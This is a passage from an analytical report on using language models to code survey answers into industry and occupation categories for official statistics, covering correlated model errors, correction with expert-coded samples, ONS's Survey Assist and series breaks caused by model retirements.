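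Counting identical wrong answers has a similar weakness. Suppose that every vague description fits exactly two codes, as "retail sale of meat products" did in Zambia. Two models that are both wrong must then have picked the same wrong code, so they would agree on 100% of their shared errors even if each had chosen at random. The chance rates of 13% and 33% apply only if every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of an exam.

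Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model. They treated every answer option as a separate item to account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

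This does not settle the matter, because the method estimates a question's difficulty from how many models fail it. If all the models have the same blind spot, the method attributes their shared failures to hard questions. The team demonstrated this with 40 models of one type, random forests, that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The random forests seemed independent when compared only with one another. Their shared errors became visible when the team added other types of model that got different cases wrong.

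Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM data cannot show whether models share faults beyond what question difficulty explains. Some excess agreement remained among the more varied models on Hugging Face, and models with similar patterns of success and failure tended to come from the same developer or model family. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough definition of independence can explain any pattern of agreement, so analysts have to decide in advance which causes of agreement they will treat as normal.

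In the example, the second model fails to correct 130 records, whether the shared mistakes come from vague answers or from similar training. The cause matters when the statistical office chooses a remedy. If the answers are vague, a follow-up question to the respondent will help more than another supplier, and clerks who read the same answers would make many of the same mistakes. If similar training is the cause, the office needs to use a different kind of model or people as the check.

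Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. To make critical systems safer, some proposed having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and taking the majority result. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Every version was right more than 99% of the time, but at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than independent mistakes would produce.

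The students worked separately, so copying is an unlikely explanation. Some cases were probably hard for everyone. The experiment shows that programs can fail together without sharing any component, which supports Jo and colleagues but is also a reason to be cautious about relying on separate suppliers.

### Labelling political texts

Exam questions are a poor substitute for survey answers, and political texts are a closer match. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, had models label political texts that people had already labelled. For each task, they compared the five best combinations of a language model and a set of instructions with RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that they had trained on human-labelled texts from the same task.

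Their measure starts from all the texts that at least one of two models got wrong, and gives the percentage that both got wrong.

| Task | Two language models | A language model and RoBERTa | If errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, civil or uncivil | 52% | 24% | 13% |
| Texts about threats | 63% | 27% | 12% |

The five language models used on the texts about threats came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral and included GPT-5.5, so neither old models nor a single supplier can explain the 63%.

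The RoBERTa results also suggest that difficulty does not explain all the overlap in errors. All five language models mislabelled 298 of the tweets, about one in ten, but RoBERTa labelled 182 of those correctly, so most of them were not impossible to label.

RoBERTa had an advantage because it had learned the human labellers' habits from their past work, while the language models had only instructions and, in some cases, a few examples. An office's own classifier has the same advantage. The French and Spanish industry-coding programs are more like RoBERTa than like a rented model. If an office adopts a language model, the program it was about to retire might be a better check on the new model's results than another firm's language model.

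It would have to use that opinion carefully. In a vote, five language models with the same wrong label would outvote RoBERTa. Sending every disagreement to a clerk would catch more mistakes but create a lot of work, since 46% of the tweets were mislabelled by at least one of the six models. A different type of model may also make some of the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors between two kinds of model used to grade other models' work.

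### Copies, mixtures and forecasts

A second copy of the same model adds even less than a second firm's model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small Meta model bet on the answers to questions. The copies could differ because the model chose its words partly at random. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the effective-number formula the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using forty copies hardly raised that number. The ten together were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone.

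Mixing models helped only a little. Across small models from four developers, the average error correlation was 0.40, so ten such models provide about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten models that graded other models' answers, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent models.

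Begin and colleagues' models chose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. They did not predict events, so "forecasters" is a loose term for them. Models that learned from the same text may well have picked up the same misconceptions, which would raise the correlation.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a late stage of training that steers a model towards the kind of answer people prefer. They compared versions of an open model from before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This is good evidence that the stage makes one model more repetitive, but weaker evidence that it makes rival firms' models alike, because each comparison was between copies of a single model.

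In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

The 0.77 figure exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose half the questions end in yes, and two people each toss their own coin to decide whether to forecast 40% or 60%. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because the outcomes vary far more than the forecasts do. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research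 on different questions.

All three models overestimated the chance of a yes answer, by an average of 7, 12 and 14 percentage points. This result is less striking, but it is better evidence of a shared bias, the kind of error that would push several countries' figures in the same direction.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had passed to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the human forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted. But both were moving towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out.

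Before ChatGPT, people and models already tended to be wrong about the same subjects. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only five subject areas. But if Spiro is right, models and clerks may also share some errors, and an office that checks its model against clerks would miss those shared errors.

### Jobs on which the models disagree

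The evidence on AI and jobs, however, seems to suggest that different models make different mistakes. Economists often use a language model to score how exposed each occupation is to AI, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same tasks and scoring rules. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

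Yin's article for the research network IZA, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, names four models: GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The share of occupations with high direct exposure to AI ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model.

The choice of model also changed the economic findings. Estimates of how exposure affected individuals differed by a factor of 2.4. At county level, one set of scores gave a statistically significant negative effect and another gave a positive one that was not significant. The second result is not evidence of a benefit, but a researcher with those scores would have found no harm. The team recommends that researchers report results from several models, and also calls it circular to measure a technology with the technology itself, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*

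These findings are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, split a model's rating into four parts:

rating = true value + error common to all models + error particular to one model or its maker + chance.

Exam questions have correct answers, and the models learned most of their facts from much the same text. When that text contains a misconception or omits a topic, such as the Zambian drink kachasu, the models are likely to make the same error. To score exposure, a model also has to decide how much time AI must save, and how reliably, before a task counts as exposed. Text on the internet doesn't establish a standard threshold, so each developer's later training probably leads its model to a different one.

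Henseke and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They had nine models score the tasks in British jobs. The models largely agreed on which jobs were more exposed, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but disagreed on how exposed the jobs were. The share of jobs that scored above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from less than 0.1% to 38% across the models.

Models also agree more on more concrete questions. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), fourteen models scored groups of Chinese job advertisements. Their agreement was 0.92 for manual skill but only 0.57 for how far the work complements human abilities, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Exposure scores can still be stable. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which used a different measure of exposure, three models gave a score of zero to almost the same share of tasks, between 42.8% and 43.9%.

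Models that disagree with each other can still share an error, and Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a bias common to all nine models.

Studies also disagree on whether changing firms matters more than changing versions. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), two Anthropic models' scores on 114 tasks had a correlation of 0.77, but their correlations with an OpenAI model's scores were only 0.41 and 0.31. Henseke and colleagues compared more models on 1,100 combinations of task and occupation, and found that scores changed as much between one firm's versions as between firms. Their broader evidence deserves more weight. For a statistical office, it means that an upgrade from the same supplier could cause a series break as large as a change of supplier would.

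Classification coding involves both facts and judgement. "Baker in a bread factory" has a factual answer, while "sells chicken" requires a guess about what is typical. *Reassessing the role of intermediaries in exports* (2026) shows how much models can disagree when classifying firms. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sorted 7,600 wholesale and retail exporters into intermediaries, export arms and vertically integrated firms. ChatGPT classified 66% of them as intermediaries, Claude 52% and Gemini 50%. Each pair of models agreed on only 69% to 73% of the firms.

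When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so an office that ran two of these models would learn that many codes needed checking. But if two countries with identical exporters chose different models, their published shares could differ by 16 points. Buying from different firms can protect an average across countries from a common error, but it makes comparisons between those countries worse.

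### A test for occupation and industry codes

No published study appears to have measured how much language models' errors overlap when they assign occupation, industry or product codes. Some come close. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) compared models from three firms on open-ended German survey answers, but those answers were about why people take part in surveys. Kononykhina and Jarck used language models to code the occupations of Afghan and Syrian refugees in Germany and checked the results against expert codes. Rossow and colleagues ran seven models on the same 1,000 Zambian records, which is most of what is needed to test for overlap. But all seven relied on the same search, which missed the right code for 12% of industry answers.

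A newer experiment with a single language model shows where errors might overlap. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) used a system built on a small open model to code 36,062 job descriptions from AsiaLymph, a health study. The system matched the experts' four-digit code 42.6% of the time, compared with between 18% and 26% for three older coding programs on the same dataset.

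All four programs did badly on managers. The new system coded 13.6% of them correctly, and the older programs 11.6%, 6.6% and 4.5%. Even if no two programs were ever right about the same manager, these figures total only 36.3%, so at least 63.7% of managers received a wrong code from all four, assuming that each program coded the same records. The programs use different techniques, so a shared language model can't be the cause.

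The experts' codes may be part of the problem, since pairs of coding centres in the same study agreed on only 51% to 56% of four-digit codes. The new system also made systematic mistakes, such as giving more than half of the bookkeepers the code for accounting clerks. An average across all occupations would hide such a pattern, so a test of overlap needs separate results for each category.

Several statistical offices could run such a test together:

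1. Each office draws a random sample of about 2,000 real survey answers. The countries should include some whose languages are rare in training text. Two experts code every answer without seeing each other's codes or any model's, and a third settles disagreements. The office keeps all the codes.
2. The same models code every sample in its original language with equivalent instructions. They should include models from rival firms, two versions from one firm and each office's existing program. Each language model runs once with its own search and once with a common one, which separates the search's errors from the model's.
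3. For each category in each country, the offices publish how often each model was wrong, how often two models were wrong together and how often they gave the same wrong code. They also publish how much each model raised or lowered the category's share.
4. The offices repeat the comparison using only answers on which the first two experts agreed. Clerks code a part of each sample as well, to show how much their errors overlap with one another's and with the models'.

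The fourth step addresses much of Jo and colleagues' objection because it judges difficulty by whether experts agree, not by how many models fail. If most of the overlap disappeared on answers where the experts agreed, vague answers would be its main cause, and offices should improve their questions before paying for a second model. If the overlap remained, and the models also gave the same wrong codes in several countries, a second supplier would offer little protection against shared errors.

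A sample of 2,000 records is large enough only for broad groups. If 4.5% of workers are managers, as in AsiaLymph, the sample would contain about 90 managers, and an overlap of 64% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. An occupation with one worker in 1,000 would appear about twice. For small categories that matter, such as AI-related jobs, the offices would have to draw extra records and give them less weight when calculating totals.

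## Can an office find and correct its model's errors?

A shared model does much less harm if each office can measure and remove the model's error in its own country. To do this, an office needs a gold-standard sample, a random sample of records that experts code without the model. The office can then compare the experts' codes with the model's to see how often the model is wrong and in which direction, and use the result to correct its published share.

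### Two ways to correct a share

Suppose a model codes 100,000 survey answers and puts 27.5% of workers in retail. Experts and the model both code a separate random sample of 1,000 answers from the same population.

| | Model: retail | Model: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: retail | 214 | 87 | 301 |
| Experts: other | 63 | 636 | 699 |
| Total | 277 | 723 | 1,000 |

One way to correct the 27.5% is to treat the table as a list of misclassification rates and work backwards. The model found 214 of the 301 retail workers, or 71.1%, and wrongly added 63 of the 699 others, or 9.0%. If it did the same in the 100,000 answers, the true share *p* satisfies

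0.275 = 0.711*p* + 0.090(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 0.185/0.621, or 29.8%. This is the earlier misclassification formula in reverse. With several hundred industries, the office needs a table with a row and a column for each, and has to solve for all the shares at once.

The other way is prediction-powered inference. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues gave it that name in 2023, though survey statisticians have long known the basic calculation as a difference estimator. The office takes the average difference between the experts and the model in the small sample and adds it to the model's estimate from the large one:

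27.5% + (30.1% − 27.7%) = 29.9%.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in this figure. To calculate it, the office scores each record +1 if only the experts chose retail, −1 if only the model did, and 0 if they agreed. With 15% of records in disagreement, the variance of these scores is 0.15 − 0.024², or about 0.149. The standard error of their average is √(0.149/1,000), or 1.22 percentage points. Sampling error in the 100,000 answers adds very little, so the total standard error is about 1.2 points. The experts' 1,000 codes alone would give 30.1%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

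The improvement is smaller than the large sample suggests. An office could get the same precision without the model by having experts code about 1,390 answers instead of 1,000. A refined version of the method gives the model's codes less weight when they are noisy and would reduce the standard error here to about 1.1 points.

Working backwards from the misclassification rates is less precise still, with a standard error of about 1.8 points in this example. An office with a fresh sample would do better to ignore the model than to use this method. The method is more useful when the expert codes are a year old and the economy has changed. If the model now puts 24.0% in retail and its misclassification rates are the same as before, the true share is about 24.2%, whereas adding last year's difference of 2.4 points would give 26.4%. But the method can also produce a negative share, as it would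 if the model put only 8% in retail, less than the 9% it wrongly adds.

Neither method corrects individual records, so a researcher who uses the office's data to compare wages in retail and manufacturing is still working with the codes the model assigned. The researcher also needs the expert sample to correct the comparison.

### Correction in several countries

Suppose 27 offices use this model and it understates retail by 2.4 points in each country. The average of the countries' figures is then also 2.4 points too low. If every office corrects its figure with its own 1,000 expert-coded records, each figure still has a random error of about 1.2 points. These errors mostly cancel in the average, so its typical error falls to 1.2/√27, or about 0.2 points, as long as the experts code the records correctly.

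The offices can't get this result by borrowing one country's sample. In the earlier example, 30% of workers in each of two countries were in retail, but the model reported 30.5% where most were shop staff and 21.5% where most were street sellers. If the second country applied the first country's correction of −0.5 points, it would publish 21.0%, even further from the true 30%.

The same reasoning applies within a country. A national correction may be wrong for a region where retail consists mostly of market stalls. Correcting twelve regions separately, with 1,000 records each, would require experts to code 12,000 records.

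Errors are harder to correct for small industries. A sample of 1,000 contains about ten people from an industry that employs 1% of workers. If the model misses four of them and wrongly adds five others, the margin of error on the corrected share is about 0.6 points, so the office could say only that the industry employs between 0.4% and 1.6% of workers. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 35,000 expert-coded records. The office can save work by checking more of the records that the model assigned to the industry and giving each one less weight in the total. This finds the workers whom the model wrongly added, but the ones it missed could be anywhere in the other 99% of records.

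A correction also applies to only one version of the system, including the instructions and the search that produces the shortlist. When a new version arrives, the office can first run it on the existing expert-coded records if they are recent. But if staff used those records to improve the instructions, the new version will probably do better on them than on other answers, and the office needs a new sample for an unbiased estimate.

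These checks could use up much of the time that a model saves. If two experts each spend two minutes on a record, coding 1,000 records every three months takes about 267 hours a year. That is about three quarters of the saving that Rzeczpospolita reported for ONS's coding tool. The model would then save little time, so the better argument for using it would be more accurate or more detailed figures.

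### How ONS plans to check Survey Assist

Without Survey Assist's follow-up questions, every respondent to the online Transformed Labour Force Survey gets the same questions, and a matching program assigns the codes afterwards. ONS can't go back to clear up a vague answer. In the Survey Assist prototype, Google's Gemini wrote one open and one closed follow-up question.

ONS published its record of the tool in October 2025 and listed the model as Gemini 1.5 Flash, with no extra training on ONS data. It planned to tell respondents that AI had written the questions and to let them skip unsuitable ones. It also expected to mark the codes that came from a follow-up so that analysts could study them separately.

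For the development phase, ONS described clerical checks on thousands of coded answers. ONS expects no routine clerical review once the tool is in operation. Instead, a program will regularly run the model on a fixed set of expert-coded answers and report its accuracy and consistency, including after Google updates the model. Analysts will also look at the overall balance of codes before publication and investigate industries that seem too large or too small.

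ONS rules out clerical review because the tool could run millions of times a year. That volume is a good reason not to check every record, but the number an office has to check depends on the precision it wants and hardly at all on how many the model codes. A random sample of 1,000 a quarter would be enough for broad industries. The online survey already relies on automatic coding, so Survey Assist would not remove a human check from it. But the record describes only how ONS would notice a change in the model's performance, with no step for correcting a published share.

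The fixed set is less useful when the model writes the questions, because it can contain people's answers to the standard questions but not their replies to questions that a future version of Gemini will write. For testing, ONS planned to use its coded answers to build "personas" that respond to such questions. If a language model plays the personas, one model is helping to test another, and its replies may be clearer than those of a real person in a hurry.

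Expert coding would not catch every fault in the questions either. Suppose a closed question offers a market trader only "shop" and "restaurant", and the trader picks "shop". An expert who reads that reply will agree with the model's wrong code. ONS could look for such faults by giving a random part of the sample a standard follow-up question and comparing the results.

### The 1,000-person test and the tool's status

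ONS later tested the follow-up questions on 1,000 people. According to Rzeczpospolita, an extra question allowed ONS to classify the work of 43% of respondents more precisely, and the share who completed the survey did not fall. The steady completion rate is encouraging because extra questions often annoy people. But a more precise code can still be wrong, and the article gives no accuracy rate. It also gives no comparison with a fixed follow-up question, which would be cheaper and would not change whenever Google updates its model.

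In its record, ONS rejects another alternative, having respondents look up their own job in a list, because the classifications are so complex. Newer evidence makes this less certain. *Evaluating a respondent-led look-up tool for occupation coding* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,195 adults in England, in which such a tool had a coding success rate of 86.8%. The experiment covered occupations, but ONS developed Survey Assist for industries first, and the experiment doesn't show that a list would work as well for those. A list also has the advantage of changing only when the office changes it.

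Survey Assist does not yet affect the official unemployment or employment figures. McKeown and Lambert report that a July 2026 assessment found the new survey was not ready to replace the old one. ONS also thought it too early to publish even research results from the new survey, and will decide in July 2027 whether to switch, as Allwork.Space's *U.K. delays labor market survey overhaul to 2027* (2026) reports. Survey Assist could not yet code occupations in 2025, but ONS's public code repository, *SOC Classification Utils*, had a working procedure for them by June 2026.

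It is unclear which model Survey Assist uses now. Google Cloud ended access to the Gemini 1.5 models on 24 September 2025, five weeks before ONS published its record, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* (2026). ONS wrote that it might move to Gemini 2.0, but Google has since retired that too, and ONS does not appear to have named a replacement. Survey Assist's code still requires Google's cloud tools, so Google is probably still the supplier.

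*AI-Assisted Survey Creation and Real-Time Feedback Intelligence* (2025), a blog post, quotes ONS as saying that it has already used ClassifAI, the program on which Survey Assist builds, to code occupations in its annual earnings survey, which has about 174,000 employee returns. ONS called this the first time it had applied AI directly in a statistical process. This fits Rzeczpospolita's report that a Google language model already affects some British figures, which would include those on earnings. The quality of the checks therefore matters now, whatever happens to the new labour force survey.

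### When the supplier changes the model

A rented model may last a year, which is short compared with the decades a statistical series may run. The table shows four of Google's models, with dates from Google Cloud's *Model versions* (2026) and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's announcements.

| Model | Released | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
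| Gemini 1.5 Flash, second version | September 2024 | Retired in September 2025 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | Retired in June 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | Since 1 December 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has answered its requests |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | From 15 December 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon will answer its requests |

The last two rows describe Google's service for developers, where requests for the old model can be redirected to its successor. On Google Cloud, which ONS's record links to, a request for a retired model typically produces an error message. An office would much prefer the error because, although it stops production, somebody notices. With automatic redirection, the codes keep arriving but may be different. Google Cloud also offers names that always point to the newest version in a model family, so an office that uses one can get a new model without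 changing anything itself.

If the old model understates the retail share by 2.4 points and its replacement has no bias, the switch raises the published share from 27.5% to 29.9% even if retail employment stays the same. The new figure is more accurate, but the break in the series looks like growth. If the office switches on 1 December and codes answers as they arrive, the new model codes about a third of the fourth quarter's answers. The published share then rises by 0.8 points in that quarter and 1.6 in the next, which looks more like a trend than a change of method.

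If several countries rent the same model, their series could all break in the same quarter. An economist who saw retail employment rise in all these countries would probably look for a common economic cause, and the agreement between them would seem to confirm the rise. No published series is known to have broken this way, although outsiders would struggle to recognise a case.

An office measures a break by running the old and new versions of the model on the same answers. Suppose the versions disagree on 6% of 10,000 records and the new one raises the retail share by 2.4 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 0.24 points, compared with about 0.64 if each version had coded a different 10,000 people. If the model is cheap enough to run both versions on all 100,000 records, the standard error falls to about 0.08 points. The office can then publish the size of the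 break or recode the older answers. It still needs expert codes to find out which version is right.

An office that has kept its old answers and codes can make this comparison even after the supplier withdraws the old model, because only the new one has to run. Survey Assist's follow-up questions shape the answers, so ONS would instead need to assign respondents at random to the old or new version while both still work. That comparison would be less precise than running the new model on the same saved answers, because it would use two separate groups of people.

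The effect of Survey Assist could also be hard to separate from that of the new survey. In its *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026), the Office for Statistics Regulation asks ONS to publish a comparison of estimates from the new and old surveys. If ONS introduces the survey and the tool together, either could cause a jump in an industry's share. Leaving the tool off for a random part of the sample would show how much of the jump it caused.

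### Is replacing a model easy?

Thindberg is right that one AI model is easy to swap for another in the software itself. In the simplest case, a developer changes one name in a settings file. For a chat assistant or programming tool, that may be nearly all the work.

A coding system needs more preparation, and the supplier may leave little time for it. Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 16 October 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 18 September, Google wrote that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. It announced the end of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2 November, according to Releasebot, and began redirecting requests 29 days later, a shorter period than ONS's six-week publication lag. Some developers reported in a Google forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, that the model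 had stopped working before the October date. These are individual complaints, but one described an application as completely offline.

The replacement model may not accept the old model's settings. In July 2026 Google deprecated temperature, which an office sets to zero so that the model always chooses its most likely answer. Google's notices list the removal of such settings among the changes for users moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to its replacement.

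Rules about where data can be processed can be another obstacle. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a developer of a family wellness application wrote that its data had to stay in Canada, but Google's suggested replacements seemed to offer processing only in the United States, the EU or worldwide. A statistical office with a similar rule might have to change supplier because of a routine upgrade.

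Suppliers also retire the embedding models used in the search stage. Vectors from two models are generally not comparable, so the office has to convert the whole classification again with the new model, and the new search may put different codes on the shortlist. Google ended one such model, text-embedding-004, on its developer service in January 2026 but planned to keep it on Google Cloud until April 2027. Two offices using the same model could therefore have breaks in their series more than a year apart. An office can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of an open embedding model, such as the one in ONS's ClassifAI trial.

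An office can easily swap its model, but it is harder to keep the series comparable afterwards. The office has to rerun its tests, measure the break in the series and estimate a new correction for every category it publishes. If it already has the expert-coded sample, it can do most of this within weeks using stored answers. Otherwise, it first has to recruit and train experts.

### How a check can fail

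Both correction methods move the published figure towards the experts' figure, so they also reproduce the experts' mistakes. If the experts in the example overstate retail's share of workers by 1 percentage point, the corrected share will also be 1 point too high. Expert codes can be quite unreliable, as the disagreements between coding centres in the AsiaLymph study showed. Coding each record twice reduces careless mistakes but not a misunderstanding that all the experts share. For vague answers, the only real remedy is to ask a few hundred respondents for more detail soon after the interview.

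Experts who see the model's answer first can do more damage than careless ones. People tend to accept a plausible suggestion, especially when they have hundreds of records to check. In the example, the experts and the model disagreed on 150 records. Suppose the experts had seen the model's codes first and accepted them for half of the disagreements in each direction. The measured difference would shrink from 2.4 points to 1.2, and the office would publish 28.7% instead of the more accurate 29.9%. The standard error would also fall, from about 1.2 points to 0.9, so the office would be more confident in the worse estimate.

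Reviewing only the records that the model marks as uncodable has a similar effect. Clerks never see a street seller whom the model classified with high confidence as working in a restaurant. The review improves the records they check, but it can't show how accurate the rest are.

A fixed test set is useful for comparing two versions of a model because the records stay the same, but it becomes outdated. Suppose a new kind of job grows to 5% of the workforce after the office builds its set, and the model codes 80% of the older jobs correctly but only 40% of the new ones. Its real accuracy is then 78%, while the test still shows 80%. That gap is small, but the model miscodes 60% of workers in the new jobs, which may be the jobs users most want to know about. Staff can also adjust the model's instructions until it does well on the test records without improving on others. An office therefore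 needs a fresh random sample as well as the fixed set.

### Models as judges

An office can use a second model to judge the first model's codes at almost no cost, but the judge will mark a wrong code as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that model judges therefore overrate models that share their errors.

In a hypothetical example, a judge codes 850 of 1,000 records correctly, and two candidate models each code 700 correctly. Each candidate is scored by how often it agrees with the judge. The first makes 140 of the judge's 150 mistakes, with the same wrong codes, so it agrees with the judge on 830 records and scores 83%. The second candidate's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. It and the judge are both wrong on only about 45 records, and if they never give the same wrong code, they agree on about 595, for a score of about 60%. Both candidates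 are 70% accurate, but an office that trusted the judge would choose the first, whose mistakes it is less able to detect.

A vote among several models has the same weakness. The UK's Department for Transport uses one to sort public comments on its plans into themes, and assigns a theme only if a majority of language models agree. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reports that the tool uses Gemini models, and that an evaluation found it systematically less accurate for certain demographic groups. People review the list of themes, which guards against badly chosen themes, but the models assign each comment by vote. Consultation results are not official statistics, but the task is similar to classification coding.

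A second model can still help an office decide which records its experts should look at first. The office should estimate the error from a random sample that experts code without seeing either model's answer.

### What the guidance requires

The general rules for official statistics cover coding models, though they were not written with them in mind. The UN's Fundamental Principles require offices to publish information on their methods. Under the European Statistics Code of Practice, offices should measure and document both sampling errors and other errors, such as wrong industry codes. An EU office that published figures from a language model without estimating the model's error would struggle to show that it followed the Code of Practice. Neither document specifies how many records an office should check, how often, or what it should do when a supplier changes the model.

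More specific guidance has begun to appear, including a UNECE framework on the responsible use of AI in official statistics. According to The Living Library, the framework sets out principles that include fairness, accountability, transparency and validity, with guidelines and examples. UNECE offers it as practical guidance, so offices can choose whether to follow it. Choi and colleagues had earlier warned that opaque models threaten accuracy and impartiality, and that dependence on a vendor could disrupt production. They also describe how the Australian office told users that it had drafted its occupation list with AI and how people had reviewed it. No stakeholder objected, which suggests that an office can disclose its use of AI without losing users' trust, though it doesn't show that the list's descriptions were right.

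In Britain, public bodies describe their algorithms in a standard public record, which is how the details of Survey Assist became known. Under the form's heading for model performance, ONS described its instructions to Gemini and its planned tests but gave no accuracy figure. That is understandable for a tool in development, but the form evidently allows an office to publish a record without one. The model's name also went out of date before the record appeared, so publishing a record once is not enough for a model that changes every year.

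The main gap seems to be the lack of agreed standards for evaluating what language models produce. *AI and quality in official statistics* (2025), a conference paper that draws on ONS's early projects, describes this as a significant challenge. Many offices have no internal rules to use instead, as the European survey of machine-learning users showed.

Offices could fill much of this gap by publishing a short note with each series that a model helped to code. The note would give the exact versions of the language model and the embedding model, the date of the last change, the size and age of the expert-coded sample, and the model's error in each broad category before and after correction. If several offices published such notes, they could compare them to see whether the same model was biasing their figures in the same direction.
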